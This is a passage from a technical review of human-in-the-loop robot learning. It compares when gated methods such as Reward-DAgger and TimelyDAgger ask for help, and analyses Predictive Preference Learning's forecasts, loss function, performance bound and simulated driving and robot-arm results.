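After two rounds, average success over the four tasks had risen from 49% to 64% with Reward-DAgger, 55% with Diff-DAgger and 53% with ThriftyDAgger. Reward-DAgger's success rate was lower than Diff-DAgger's on the marker task after one round and lower than ThriftyDAgger's on the bread task after two. Its return on human effort was lower than Diff-DAgger's in three of the twelve comparisons: stacking after one round, the marker before training and the basket after two rounds. All of these differences are small. With 20 attempts,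 one attempt changes the success rate by five percentage points, so Reward-DAgger's individual wins are weak evidence too. The overall pattern is more convincing, and so is the finding that the other two methods often asked for help during attempts that were going well, while Reward-DAgger rarely did.

Robometer-4B's training data included examples that matched or closely resembled three of the four tasks. The robot also improved on the fourth, the basket task, so the gate doesn't seem to depend on training examples like the task.

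The researchers acknowledge that the gate reacts to failures but doesn't prevent them. The arm may keep missing its grasp for several seconds before the long window shows a stall, and the short window responds only after an object has slipped. They therefore consider the method less suitable where the risk is high or mistakes are hard to undo, and suggest adding a world model to predict failures.

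### Calling too early

A robot can sometimes learn more by waiting to ask for help, even if a person is available sooner. *TimelyDAgger* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the timing of help on a simulated arm that had to open a drawer, take hold of an object in an unfamiliar position and put it in place. An expert program took over at one of six fixed times and finished each attempt. Zhao and colleagues then trained copies of the same policy on equal numbers of expert actions. The trained policy succeeded 42% of the time when the expert had taken over immediately and 78% when it had taken over at step 80.

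If the expert takes over too early, they waste corrections on things the robot can already do. Suppose a task takes 150 actions, the robot performs the first 80 well, and the expert can provide 3,000 actions in total. If the expert takes over at the start, they can give 20 demonstrations, and more than half of each shows nothing new. If they take over after action 80, they can give about 43 demonstrations of the part the robot can't do. If the expert takes over too late, they first have to undo the robot's mistake and may never demonstrate the correct approach.

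TimelyDAgger aims to identify when a robot controlled by a vision-language-action model should ask for help. One part of such a model interprets the images and the instruction, then passes a long list of numbers to the part that generates the actions. TimelyDAgger records these lists for demonstrations and finds the main directions in which they vary. While the robot is working, the method measures how much of the current list these directions can't account for and asks for help if that amount exceeds a threshold γ.

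After each takeover, the program adjusts γ according to what the expert did first. If the expert reversed the robot's last movement, the call probably came too late. If the expert did much the same as the robot would have done, it probably came too early. The new threshold is

γ_new = γ · e^(−βy),

where y is 1 after a late call, −1 after an early one and 0 if there is no clear sign. With β = 0.1, a late call lowers the threshold by about 10% and an early one raises it by about 11%. The expert doesn't have to answer any questions, but habits can mislead the program. If an operator always backs the arm away before doing anything else, the robot will call earlier and earlier.

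Zhao and colleagues compared TimelyDAgger with complete demonstrations, Diff-DAgger and a form of HG-DAgger in 15 combinations of task and model. Given the same number of expert actions, TimelyDAgger trained the most successful policy in 13 of them. Diff-DAgger did better in one, with a success rate of 84% against 81%, and HG-DAgger did better in the other, with 76% against 67%. The comparison put HG-DAgger at a disadvantage because the simulated supervisor took over only after a failure, while a person can often anticipate one. With such late takeovers, HG-DAgger did worse than complete demonstrations in 12 of the 15 combinations.

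TimelyDAgger again had the highest success rate when a real robot had to plug in a cable at each of two unfamiliar positions. Those figures come from selected sequences of 30 consecutive attempts, so they are weaker evidence than the simulations. The simulations assume that the expert can still complete the task whenever it takes over. In a car, waiting for a more instructive moment increases the chance of a crash, and the study doesn't account for that risk.

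### What each gate needs

A gate saves effort only if maintaining it takes less effort than watching the robot. Its signal may require extra networks, special training data, or new thresholds every time the policy changes. In *EQC*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026) try to avoid separate components altogether. Their policy, EqC, starts with a random action and adjusts it in small steps to raise a learned score. The program compares the rise in the score during these steps with the rise expected from the demonstrations. A large mismatch suggests that the policy is in a situation it hasn't learned to handle, and the robot asks for help after several large mismatches in a row.

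| Gate | Signal | What it needs besides the policy | Adjustment as the policy changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger, LazyDAgger | Predicted disagreement | A classifier trained on expert actions | Retrain the classifier |
| EnsembleDAgger | Variance | Several copies of the policy | Retrain all copies; thresholds set by hand |
| ThriftyDAgger | Variance and risk | Five copies, a value network and unaided test runs | Automatic, within a set budget |
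| ASkDAgger | Uncertainty about a plan | A person's verdicts on plans | Automatic, towards a set target |
| AIM | Predicted takeover | A value network and one or two watched drives | Automatic, with a set quantile |
| Reward-DAgger | Task progress | A large outside model, a camera and a written instruction | None |
| TimelyDAgger | Unfamiliar internal features | Access to the model's interior and successful demonstrations | Refit each round; threshold adapts to takeovers |
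| EqC | Mismatch in the learned score | A policy trained by this method | No separate gate to retrain |

An ensemble multiplies the computation needed to train and run the policy, which mattered little for the small networks of 2018 but is a serious burden with today's large models. Collecting failure data can be a bigger burden than the extra computation, because some gates learn from failed attempts and the robot must be allowed to fail to produce them. Even ThriftyDAgger, which doesn't require a labelled collection of failures, ran ten unaided test episodes after every 2,000 training steps on the ring task to keep its risk estimate up to date. Running such tests on a public road, rather than in a simulator, would put people at risk.

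Retuning also takes robot time. In the simulations for *Reward-DAgger*, three of the competing gates needed 50 new attempts after every round to reset their thresholds or retrain. The researchers left these three out of the real-robot tests because the 20 attempts available there gave unstable thresholds. The outside model needs no retuning but is slow, so the program consulted it only at every fourth step on the real robot.

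An outside model can also detect trouble only if it appears in the images as a loss of progress. This works when an arm drops a marker, but a car about to hit a stopped lorry is still advancing along its route, so its progress would look normal until the crash. The evidence for driving therefore comes from gates such as SafeDAgger (Zhang and Cho) and AIM (Cai and colleagues), which were tested only in simulators, with programs responding to the requests for help.

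## How does predictive preference learning work?

A gate frees the person from watching, but only if it detects trouble in time. Predictive Preference Learning (PPL), which Cai and colleagues published in October 2025, still has the person watch the machine and decide when to take over. It tries to make both easier by showing the machine's predicted path for the next second on the screen. When the person takes over, PPL also uses forecasts to turn each correction into several pieces of training data.

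### From forecast to takeover

The prediction horizon H is how many steps ahead the preview reaches. The preference horizon L, which is at most H, is the number of forecast states that receive a copy of each correction. In the driving experiments H is 10, or one second, and L is 4. Training runs as follows:

1. Every H steps, the policy proposes an action a_n for the current state.
2. A predictor computes the states that the machine would reach if it repeated a_n for H steps. The program draws this path in red if it leads to a collision and in green if it is safe.
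3. The person decides whether to take over. If they don't, the machine drives on and chooses a fresh action at every step.
4. If they do, the program stores each state s and the person's action a_h for behaviour cloning.
5. At each of these steps, the program also computes the action a_n that the policy would have taken, and forecasts the next L states under that action. It then stores a preference pair, with a_h as the better action and a_n as the worse, for the current state and for each of the L forecast states.
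6. The policy trains on both sets of data while the session continues.

The preview affects when the person takes over, and the preference pairs affect what the policy learns from the takeover. Either can be used without the other. HG-DAgger, for example, could use the preview alone. Jiang and colleagues later tested a preview and a preference loss separately on a real robot arm.

Cai and colleagues combine them because the preview creates a gap in the data. A person who sees that the car will hit an obstacle takes over while it is still safe, so the corrections come from safe states. The policy then has no examples from just in front of the obstacle, where it will end up if it repeats the mistake unsupervised, and the forecast states should supply them.

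The preview looks one second ahead but usually gives less warning than that, because it refreshes only once a second. An obstacle 1.1 seconds away isn't on the current forecast, and when the next forecast appears, the car is a tenth of a second from hitting it. If obstacles turn up evenly along the forecast, the average warning is just over half a second. A person can often see the obstacle on the screen anyway, but then the preview adds little.

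The drawn path also repeats a single action, while the policy will choose a new one at every step, so the path doesn't show the policy's plan. A car about to enter a bend may correctly still have its wheels straight, and the preview then shows it leaving the road. If a person takes over at that moment, the false alarm mainly wastes the person's time. They will also drive straight at first, so the first pairs contain two nearly identical actions and do little harm.

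### Fifty pairs from one swerve

Suppose a car travels at 10 metres a second, which is one metre per step, and a traffic cone is 9 metres ahead. The policy proposes to drive straight on, a steering action of 0. The previewed path runs through the cone, so the person takes over and steers left with an action of 0.2, where 1 is full lock.

The predictor calculates that if the car went straight for another four steps, it would be 8, 7, 6 and then 5 metres from the cone. The program stores five pairs, one for the real state at 9 metres and one for each forecast state. Each pair records 0.2 as better than 0.

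One step later, the car has moved a metre and turned slightly. The program records the person's new action, computes what the policy would do from this position and starts a new four-step forecast. The forecasts branch off from the path that the person is driving. After ten steps there are 10 × (4 + 1) = 50 pairs, along with the ten corrections that HG-DAgger would have stored. But the person has chosen only ten actions, and the other forty pairs are copies.

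### The training objective

The full loss adds the preference loss and the behaviour-cloning loss:

loss = − average over preference pairs of log σ(β log π(a_h|s̃) − β log π(a_n|s̃))
  − average over corrections of log π(a_h|s).

Here s̃ is any state in the preference data, real or forecast, and β is 0.1. For example, suppose the person's steering action is 0.2, the policy's is 0, and the policy's steering follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The logarithm of the density is then lower by 0.2²/(2 × 0.1²) = 2 at the person's action than at the policy's. Multiplying this difference of −2 by β gives −0.2, σ(−0.2) is 0.45, and the loss is −log 0.45 ≈ 0.80. If training moves the mean to 0.2, the difference becomes +2 and the loss falls to 0.60.

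The same move lowers the cloning loss by 2, ten times as much. In the states that the person drove through, the policy therefore learns mostly from cloning. The preference pairs matter more in the forecast states, which have no demonstrations to clone.

The preference loss does not stop the policy's mean from moving past 0.2. If the mean reaches 0.5, the loss for this pair drops further, to 0.37, because a sharper turn makes driving straight even less likely compared with the person's action. Where both losses apply to the same state, cloning holds the mean at about 0.21. In a forecast state, only the network's tendency to treat similar states alike restrains the mean. This is probably one reason the policy failed almost every test when Cai and colleagues removed the cloning loss.

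The objective comes from machine translation. In *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to prefer the better of two translations of a sentence. An earlier method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), measures each output's probability relative to the probability a fixed reference model gives it, which doubles the memory and computing time. Xu and colleagues replaced the reference with one that gives every output the same probability, so the reference term cancels out of the difference and leaves the loss above. They also used a cloning term to keep the model close to the preferred translations.

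This suits a robot that starts untrained. DPO worked about as well in the driving test by Cai and colleagues, but its reference policy was cloned from 10,000 expert demonstrations, the kind of work PPL aims to save. PPL differs from the translation method more in its data than in its formula. In translation, people or scoring models compared the candidate translations of each sentence, whereas nobody has judged the two steering actions at 5 metres from the cone.

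### Two ways to forecast

In the main experiments, the predictor is the simulator itself. The program runs it up to ten steps ahead, holding a_n constant, and records the states. This takes about a hundredth of a second, since the simulator runs at up to 1,000 frames a second on an ordinary processor. A real car has no such simulator, because nobody knows its physical parameters exactly and other drivers are unpredictable.

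Cai and colleagues therefore also tried the kinematic bicycle model, which merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into one, and assumes that the tyres don't slip sideways. Kong, Pfeiffer and colleagues, in *Kinematic and Dynamic Vehicle Models for Autonomous Driving Control Design*, give the equations. For a short time step Δt, they become

φ = arctan(l_r tan δ / (l_f + l_r))
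x ← x + v cos(ψ + φ) Δt
y ← y + v sin(ψ + φ) Δt
ψ ← ψ + (v / l_r) sin φ Δt
v ← v + a Δt.

The position is (x, y), the heading is ψ, the speed is v and the acceleration is a. The front wheels point at an angle δ to the car's body, and φ is the resulting angle between the body and the direction of travel. The model needs only two measurements of the car, the distances l_f and l_r from the centre of mass to the front and rear axles.

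Kong and colleagues drove a car with l_f = 1.105 m and l_r = 1.738 m. If a steering action of 0.2 turns its front wheels by 5 degrees, then at 10 metres a second φ is 3.1 degrees and the car turns at about 18 degrees a second. With steps of a tenth of a second, the car has moved 0.57 metres sideways after five steps, 1.01 after seven, 1.28 after eight and 1.57 after nine. If it must move 1.1 metres sideways to clear the cone, the person's swerve from 9 metres away succeeds.

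This version of the predictor assumes all other traffic stands still. It runs at about 3,000 frames a second, three times as fast as the simulator, and using it made little difference to the trained policy in MetaDrive.

Each forecast state must include sensor readings as well as the car's position, because the policy chooses its action from those readings. A simulator can calculate them from its map. For a policy that works from camera images, the predictor would have to generate images from places the car has never been, which requires something closer to a world model than a bicycle model.

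### When the bicycle model misleads

Kong and colleagues compared the model's forecasts with measurements from a real car on a winding track, at an average speed of 13.8 metres a second. With time steps of 0.1 seconds, the average error was 0.16 metres after 0.4 seconds and 0.40 metres after 0.8 seconds. With L = 4, the preference pairs use only the first 0.4 seconds, so this error would affect them less than the far end of the preview. But the model in this test received the driver's actual steering and acceleration, whereas PPL's predictor holds one action constant, which adds further error.

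The model does worst in hard turns, where the tyres slip outwards and the car turns more widely than forecast. In another test, a controller that relied on the model followed a gently winding path with an average error of 0.41 metres at 10 metres per second and 1.08 metres at 15. That path requires a peak sideways acceleration of about 1.6 metres per second squared at the lower speed and 3.6 at the higher one. The swerve around the cone requires about 3.1, so it is closer to the higher-speed case, in which the forecasts failed. *A Simple Dynamic Model for Aggressive, Near-Limits Trajectory Planning* (2017) similarly warns planners that paths based on a bicycle model may be impossible to drive, or overcautious if the safety margins are too large.

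Because the forecast treats other traffic as stationary, it can produce both false alarms and missed collisions. If the car is following another with an 8-metre gap and both are travelling at a steady 10 metres a second, the forecast shows it hitting the car in front. Anyone who trusted the forecast would take over unnecessarily. If an oncoming car is 18 metres away and both cars are travelling at 10 metres a second, they will meet in 0.9 seconds, but the forecast shows them still 8 metres apart after one second. A person can correct for these errors by watching the traffic, but a simulated expert that takes over only when the forecast shows a crash cannot.

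### Does one correction suit every forecast state?

PPL copies the person's action unchanged because nobody knows what the person would have done in a state that never occurred. In the cone example, the copied steering action of 0.2 clears the cone from 9 or 8 metres away but not from 7, 6 or 5, so in three of the first five pairs the preferred action is a turn that would still hit the cone.

Those pairs may still be useful. A preference pair assumes only that 0.2 is better than driving straight, and at 5 metres it is at least a turn in the right direction. Using the copied action as a demonstration requires the stronger assumption that the person would choose 0.2 there. When Cai and colleagues cloned the copied actions instead of comparing them with the rejected ones, the policy did slightly worse than one that ignored the forecast states.

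In other cases even the weaker claim is false. Suppose cones close the road, and the person turns left into a side street at the last point where the car can still make the turn. A few steps later, the same turn would hit the wall on the far corner, while driving straight would leave room to brake before the cones. The copied pairs still mark the turn as better in those states. The same can happen in Nut Assembly, a simulated task in which a robot arm has to grasp a metal ring. If the arm is about to pass the ring, the person is right to close the gripper, but six steps later on the forecast path, the gripper would miss the ring.

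PPL also copies the rejected action, a_n, to later steps, but four steps on, the policy might have started to brake by itself, so a_n would no longer be its mistake. A takeover may also continue briefly after the danger has passed. If the person and the policy then steer in different but equally safe ways, PPL still stores the policy's action as the worse one. Jiang and colleagues avoid both problems by pairing a predicted sequence of actions with the sequence the robot then carried out from the same physical state, and by leaving out the prediction displayed when the person lets go.

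Li, Della Santina and Kober (2026), in *Old Experience, New Lessons*, also train on labels that nobody has checked. Later versions of a policy relabel states that an earlier version went through, and the program accepts a label if those versions agree. Since they may all agree on the same mistake, the policy doesn't have to match the label. An action is acceptable if it is no further from the label than the robot's original action was, and Li and colleagues assume only that a good action lies within that range.

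For the cone, a label of 0.2 and an original action of 0 would allow any steering from 0 to 0.4. In the bicycle model, steering at 0.4 just clears the cone even from 5 metres away, so the range contains a good action in all five states. At the side street, the range would still fail because it excludes braking in a straight line.

### The performance bound

Cai and colleagues prove a limit on how far the trained policy can fall short of the person. Here J is the expected total reward, discounted by γ for every step of delay, whereas in the bounds for cloning and DAgger it was a cost. The formal result, Theorem F.1, is

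J(person) − J(policy) ≤ U/(1 − γ) × { √[(ε + 4(βM + log 2) δ_pref)/(2β) + βM²/8] + 2δ_dist }.

U is the most that the choice of one action can change the total reward if the person acts at every later step, much like u in DAgger's bound. M is the largest difference between the log probabilities of two actions in the same state, under either the person's policy or the machine's. The remaining symbols stand for three errors:

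- The state error δ_dist measures how much the states in the preference data differ from those the policy visits when it drives alone.
- The label error δ_pref measures how much the stored pairs of actions differ from those the person and the policy would really choose in the same states.
- The training error ε is the preference loss of the trained policy minus that of the person's own policy.

The state and label errors are total variation distances. The total variation distance between two probability distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities they assign to each outcome. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if no outcome has positive probability under both.

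The proof first replaces the states the policy visits with those in the preference data, which adds 2δ_dist. In those states, the gap in reward depends on how differently the person and the policy act. When β is small, the logistic loss is nearly linear, so a low loss implies similar behaviour. The term βM²/8 accounts for the remaining curvature. The last step replaces the ideal pairs with the copied ones, which introduces δ_pref.

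L doesn't appear in the formula but affects two of the errors. Suppose that the policy, left alone, drives straight from 9 to 5 metres from the cone and then swerves by itself. The person would steer 0.2 from 9 or 8 metres away and 0.4 from any closer. Counting only those five steps of driving and the pairs from the first correction, the errors are:

| L | State error δ_dist | Label error δ_pref |
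|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 0.29 | 0.71 |

A longer L covers more of the states that the policy would reach, so the state error falls. But it also applies the correction further from where the person made it, so the label error rises. Cai and colleagues describe this trade-off, but the last row shows that both errors grow once the forecast runs past the states that the policy actually visits.

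The gap can never exceed U/(1 − γ), so the bound is informative only if the expression in braces is below 1, which requires a state error below one half. In MetaDrive, a state consists of 259 continuous readings, and the car almost never encounters exactly the same state twice. Taken literally, the distance between a finite list of such states and the continuous range that the car visits is therefore practically 1. The theorem can explain why L matters, but it provides no guarantee about a particular car.

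### What the informal version leaves out

In the main text of their paper, Cai and colleagues give a simpler version, in which the gap is at most of the order of √(ε + δ_pref) + δ_dist if β is small enough. This version omits the formal bound's βM²/8 term, which keeps the bound above zero even when all three errors are zero. With β = 0.1 and M = 3, that term alone leaves √0.1125 ≈ 0.34 in the braces, about a third of the largest possible gap.

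Shrinking β reduces this term but enlarges the one divided by 2β. The table shows the terms under the root for M = 3 and a label error of only 0.01, with no state or training error. In the part of the label term that contains βM, β cancels in the division, so that part stays at 2Mδ_pref = 0.06.

| β | (4 log 2 · δ_pref)/(2β) | 2Mδ_pref | βM²/8 | Square root of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.014 | 0.06 | 1.125 | 1.09 |
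| 0.1 | 0.139 | 0.06 | 0.113 | 0.56 |
| 0.01 | 1.386 | 0.06 | 0.011 | 1.21 |

The bound is above 1 at both the largest and the smallest β, so it is uninformative at those values. With A = ε + 4 log 2 · δ_pref, the best choice is β = 2√A/M, which makes the sum under the root M√A/2 + 2Mδ_pref. For small errors, the bound therefore shrinks with the fourth root of A, rather than the square root suggested by the informal version. Cutting the errors to a sixteenth roughly halves this part of the bound instead of reducing it to a quarter.

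Cai and colleagues define "small enough" as β ≤ 1/M². With their β of 0.1, M can be at most 3.2, so no action may be more than about 24 times as likely as another in the same state. The ratios in trained policies are usually much larger. Under the bell curve in the cone example, driving straight is e⁵⁰ times as likely as steering fully to one side, so β could be at most 0.0004.

The bound doesn't determine L either. Cai and colleagues set L to 4 for driving and table wiping and to 6 for Nut Assembly, and the driving policy performed best at 4. Finding such a value by trial and error is easy with a simulated expert, but with people each value tried requires another full training session.

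## How does predictive preference learning compare with other methods in simulation?

Cai and colleagues tested whether PPL trains better policies than other methods and how much it reduces the need for human help, neither of which the bound can show. They ran these tests in MetaDrive with five people and, separately, with a simulated expert. They also used simulated experts in two robot-arm tasks. In Table Wiping, a simulated arm has to clean marks off a whiteboard, and in Nut Assembly, it has to place a metal ring over a peg. They trained each interactive method five times, then ran every policy for 50 test episodes without an expert.

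### Results in MetaDrive

The participants were university students aged 20 to 30 with driving licences and experience of video games. Each practised until they completed ten successful runs in a row. In the experiment, they first drove one or two episodes themselves, then let the car drive and took over with a gamepad or keyboard. Cai and colleagues told them to take over only when the forecast path looked unsafe or illegal, or differed from what they wanted.

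The competing methods included Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), which treats the steps just before a takeover as bad and the steps the machine drives without objection as good enough. The table shows results after 10,000 training steps, so an intervention rate of 29% means 2,900 corrections.

| Method | Intervention rate, people | Test success, people | Intervention rate, simulated expert | Test success, simulated expert |
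|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPL | 29% | 76% | 18% | 81% |
| PVP | 49% | 46% | 25% | 56% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 32% | 45% | 29% | 49% |
| EnsembleDAgger | 38% | 36% | 32% | 41% |
| IWR | 52% | 23% | 27% | 33% |
| HACO | 63% | 11% | 26% | 36% |
| EIL | 69% | 1% | 39% | 11% |

When the participants drove alone, they succeeded 95% of the time. Behaviour cloning on 20,000 of their recorded actions produced policies that failed every test. GAIL trains a policy until a second network can't distinguish its behaviour from the expert's. With the same amount of data and a million steps of practice, it succeeded 14% of the time.

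With human supervisors, PPL's lead in test success is too large to be due to chance. The standard deviation over the five runs was 7 percentage points for PPL and 8 for PVP, so the standard error of the 30-point difference between them is about 5 points. It is less certain that PPL needs fewer corrections, because Cai and colleagues don't report how much the number of corrections varied. In one video-recorded PPL session, the person made about 1,800 corrections, well below the average of 2,900. If people differ that much, the small gap between PPL's 2,900 and ThriftyDAgger's 3,200 may be due to chance.

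PPL needed 41% fewer corrections than PVP and learned more from each one, which produced a much better policy. It needed at most 9% fewer corrections than ThriftyDAgger, but its success rate was 76%, compared with 45% for ThriftyDAgger, so nearly all of the benefit came from learning more from each correction.

These figures leave out the effort of watching. Under PPL, a person steered for 2,900 steps and watched the other 7,100. ThriftyDAgger needs the person only for the 3,200 steps when it hands over control. If watching one step takes a fraction v of the effort of steering one, PPL's total effort is 2,900 + 7,100v, which is below ThriftyDAgger's 3,200 only if v is less than about 4%. This comparison ignores the effort of responding to ThriftyDAgger's handovers and staying available for them, and PPL produces a much better policy. Still, PPL's low intervention rate doesn't make it the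 least demanding method.

A PPL experiment took only 12 minutes, which works out to about 14 steps a second. At that pace, the ten-step preview covered about 0.7 seconds of the supervisor's time, but a full second of simulated time.

### A large saving in one task and none in another

The MetaDrive results with a simulated expert come from sessions of equal length. In their main comparison, Cai and colleagues stopped PPL after 6,000 steps, when it had used 1,200 corrections and reached 80% success. PVP used 2,500 corrections in 10,000 steps, so PPL appears to need 52% fewer. At 10,000 steps, PPL had used 1,800 corrections, or 28% fewer than PVP. Stopping early made sense because the expert succeeded only 83% of the time, so PPL had little left to learn from it. A person training a real car would have to test the policy during training to know when to stop.

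The two robot-arm tasks gave very different savings.

| Method | Wiping: corrections | Wiping: all steps | Wiping: success | Nut Assembly: corrections | Nut Assembly: all steps | Nut Assembly: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPL | 0.2K | 2K | 80% | 48K | 200K | 51% |
| PVP | 2.3K | 4K | 58% | 49K | 200K | 35% |
| EIL | 2.4K | 4K | 53% | 48K | 200K | 25% |
| IWR | 2.5K | 4K | 51% | 54K | 200K | 29% |
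| HACO | 2.9K | 4K | 48% | 77K | 200K | 15% |
| Simulated expert | – | – | 84% | – | – | 60% |

In Table Wiping, PPL needed less than a tenth as many corrections as PVP because it trained for half as many steps and required intervention less often. The intervention rate was about 10% for PPL and 58% for PVP.

In Nut Assembly, PPL and PVP both called on the expert for about a quarter of the steps. But PPL's policy succeeded 51% of the time, compared with 35% for PVP, so it learned more from a similar number of corrections. The task is difficult because the gripper has to line up precisely with the ring's handle. A policy that still fails half the time needs many corrections, and the expert itself failed 40% of its attempts. Supervising the task would also be exhausting for a human, since 200,000 steps would take four hours at the pace of the driving experiment.

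The human effort PPL saves therefore depends heavily on the task, while the improvement in the final policy is more consistent. PPL beat the best competing method by 22 percentage points in Table Wiping, 16 in Nut Assembly and 24 or 25 in MetaDrive with a simulated expert. Cai and colleagues give no standard deviations for the robot-arm tasks, so the smallest lead, in Nut Assembly, is the least certain.

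### Why the preference pairs matter

Cai and colleagues tested which parts of PPL matter by removing or replacing them one at a time in MetaDrive, with the simulated expert and 10,000 training steps.

| Version | Corrections | Route completed | Test success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 1.8K | 92% | 81% |
| No preference loss | 2.0K | 72% | 42% |
| No cloning loss | 5.8K | 31% | 4% |
| Person's actions cloned in forecast states | 1.9K | 65% | 36% |
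| Random action marked as better | 2.2K | 73% | 45% |
| Random action marked as worse | 2.3K | 69% | 38% |
| DPO loss | 1.6K | 91% | 80% |
| IPO loss | 2.6K | 61% | 35% |
| SLiC-HF loss | 3.0K | 59% | 32% |
| Bicycle model as predictor | 1.9K | 91% | 78% |

Without the preference loss, success fell by almost half, from 81% to 42%, but the number of corrections rose only from 1,800 to 2,000. This may be because one crash can ruin a whole test episode, while in training the expert prevents the crash by driving for ten steps.

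Suppose a test drive lasts 30 stretches of ten steps each. A policy that makes a serious mistake in 3% of the stretches completes the drive with probability 0.97³⁰ ≈ 0.40. At 0.7%, the probability is 0.993³⁰ ≈ 0.81. Over 10,000 training steps, the same change would reduce the expert's corrections by only 230, or 2.3% of the steps. The real policies improved throughout training, so this calculation is only a rough illustration, but its result is close to the measured difference of 200. The intervention rate is therefore a poor guide to how safely a policy will drive alone.

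The version of PPL without the preference loss is close to HG-DAgger with a supervisor that sees forecasts, so it is a rough stand-in for HG-DAgger, which Cai and colleagues did not test. This version used 500 fewer corrections than PVP, although its policy was worse (42% against 56%). Adding the preference pairs saved only another 200 corrections. With a simulated expert, therefore, most of PPL's reduction in corrections relative to PVP does not come from the pairs, and their main effect is to improve the policy.

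The preference pairs helped only when they contrasted the policy's actual mistake with the person's actual correction. When Cai and colleagues replaced either action with a random one, success was about the same as without any preference loss. They report no standard deviations for these variants, and the five-run averages in their main table typically vary by 4 to 15 points. The order of the scores between 32% and 45% therefore isn't reliable, but the gap between these scores and the full method's is.

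The form of the preference loss also mattered. Of the three alternatives, only DPO did as well as the loss in PPL. IPO and SLiC-HF did no better than cloning alone and needed more corrections. IPO trains the gap between the two actions' log probabilities, measured relative to a reference policy, towards a fixed size. SLiC-HF stops pushing the probabilities apart once the gap reaches a fixed margin.

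These losses may have failed because a suitable gap in log probability varies with the distance between the actions. Suppose a policy's mean steering action equals the person's and its standard deviation is 0.1. The gap is 2 if the rejected action differs by 0.2 and 8 if it differs by 0.4, so a single target can't suit both. The settings may also have been poor, so the result doesn't rule out these losses for other robots.

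### Forecast errors and the preference horizon

Replacing the simulator with the bicycle model lowered success from 81% to 78%, which is within the normal variation between runs. This is encouraging for real cars, but the model's predictions were tested only with MetaDrive's simulated traffic and tyres.

Cai and colleagues also added random noise to the forecast states, with a magnitude (Euclidean norm) equal to a fraction ε of the state's magnitude. PPL still beat every competing method in MetaDrive and Table Wiping up to ε = 0.25. In Nut Assembly, it did so only up to ε = 0.125, as might be expected of a task that requires precise alignment.

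Random noise is an easier test than a real predictor's errors because it differs from one forecast to the next, so much of it averages out over thousands of pairs. A predictor that treats all other cars as stationary makes the same kind of mistake whenever traffic moves, and more data will not correct it.

The best preference horizon in MetaDrive was L = 4, after both 10,000 and 15,000 training steps. Success rose as L increased from 2 to 4, then levelled off and fell. This is the clearest evidence that the forecast states themselves help. Removing the preference loss is a less clear test because it also removes the pairs in states the car actually visited. The choice of L need not be exact, since with any L from 3 to 5, PPL had a higher success rate after 10,000 steps than PVP had after 15,000.

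### Did the other methods get a fair chance?

Because the simulated experts consulted forecasts for every method, PPL's lead over the other human-gated methods in those tests can't come from the preview.

Cai and colleagues do not say whether participants in the human experiments saw the preview of the forecast path when they trained the other methods. If they did, the comparison is fair but can't show the preview's effect. If they didn't, PPL's saving of 2,000 corrections over PVP combines the effects of better training and better information. Adding a group that trained PVP with the preview, or PPL without it, would separate the two effects.

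The simulated expert is a fairly good guide to which method will train the best driver, but a poor one for estimating how much work a person will have to do. The seven interactive methods rank in almost the same order by test success with human supervisors as with the simulated expert. Only IWR and HACO change places, and Spearman's rank correlation is 0.96. The correlation is only 0.43 when the methods are ranked by number of corrections. People steered about twice as much as the simulated expert when they trained PVP and IWR, 2.4 times as much with HACO, and 1.6 times as much with PPL, but only 1.1 to 1.2 times as much with the two robot-gated methods.

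Part of the difference probably lies in when people decide to take over. Teegavarapu and colleagues examined about 200,000 steps from their study of eight people supervising simulated robot arms. People tended to take over when the robot had made little or no progress over the preceding steps. The robot's chosen action at that moment was hardly worse than when they let it continue. A simulated supervisor that followed this pattern ranked six learning methods in the same order as real people did. Simulated supervisors that reacted to single bad actions or took over at random agreed with people less well.

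PPL's simulated experts use neither of these rules. They judge the next ten steps instead of the last few, and MetaDrive's expert reacts mainly to crashes and departures from the road. A rule that looks ahead may suit driving, where a car could crash before its progress stalls. The close agreement on success rates supports the rule there. Cai and colleagues report no experiments with people in Table Wiping or Nut Assembly, so the robot-arm rule has no comparable support. The more than tenfold reduction in Table Wiping depends on that rule.

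Cai and colleagues did not test PPL against AIM, an obvious competitor, although they had published that robot-gated method a few months earlier and cite it in the PPL paper. PVP succeeded in 62% of tests after 2,000 steps in the AIM experiments and in 56% after 10,000 steps in the PPL experiments, so the conditions must have differed and the two papers' results can't be used to compare AIM with PPL. Nobody has shown which of them trains a better policy for the same amount of human attention.

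EIL's score should also be treated with some caution because it depends strongly on how researchers label the steps before a takeover. In a highway simulation, *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) got poor results when it labelled the 30 steps before each takeover as bad, and better results when it left them unlabelled. PPL's participants were supposed to take over before anything went wrong, so many of the steps that EIL would penalise may have been good driving.

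### Claims about mental effort

Cai and colleagues say that the preview makes supervision less mentally demanding because people no longer have to work out where the car is heading. This is plausible, although the forecast path also gives people one more thing to watch. They report no measure of workload, such as a questionnaire, a side task or stress ratings like those in the PVP study.

Cai and colleagues also write on their project page that PPL works well with imperfect experts. Their simulated experts failed between 16% and 40% of their own tests, so PPL can learn from an imperfect expert. But the published robustness test adds errors to the forecasts rather than to the expert's corrections, and no experiment varies the quality of the expert.

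By early December 2026, no independent group appears to have repeated the experiments or used PPL as a baseline. Jiang and colleagues discuss PPL and apply a related idea to a real robot arm, but they compare their method with HG-DAgger and with a policy that learns to add a correction to each action. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* compares its method with HG-DAgger, EIL and a cost function that allows for expert mistakes. All direct comparisons between PPL and other methods therefore come from the group that developed PPL, which also developed PVP, the strongest competitor in these experiments.

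## Does prediction reduce human effort on physical robots?

PPL got its forecasts from a simulator or a bicycle model, and neither can predict what happens when a real gripper pulls on a towel. With physical robots, researchers have either shown operators the policy's planned motion and let them judge where it will lead, or trained a model to forecast trouble.

### A preview in the room

In PHIL (Proactive Human-in-the-Loop, November 2026), Jiang and colleagues use a preview. The operator of a robot arm wears a headset that draws the planned motion among the real objects in the workspace. A blue and a red trail of dots show where the two tips of the gripper will go. The trails darken towards the later actions, and the distance between them shows whether the gripper will be open or closed. Depth would be harder to judge if the same path were drawn over a camera picture on a flat screen.

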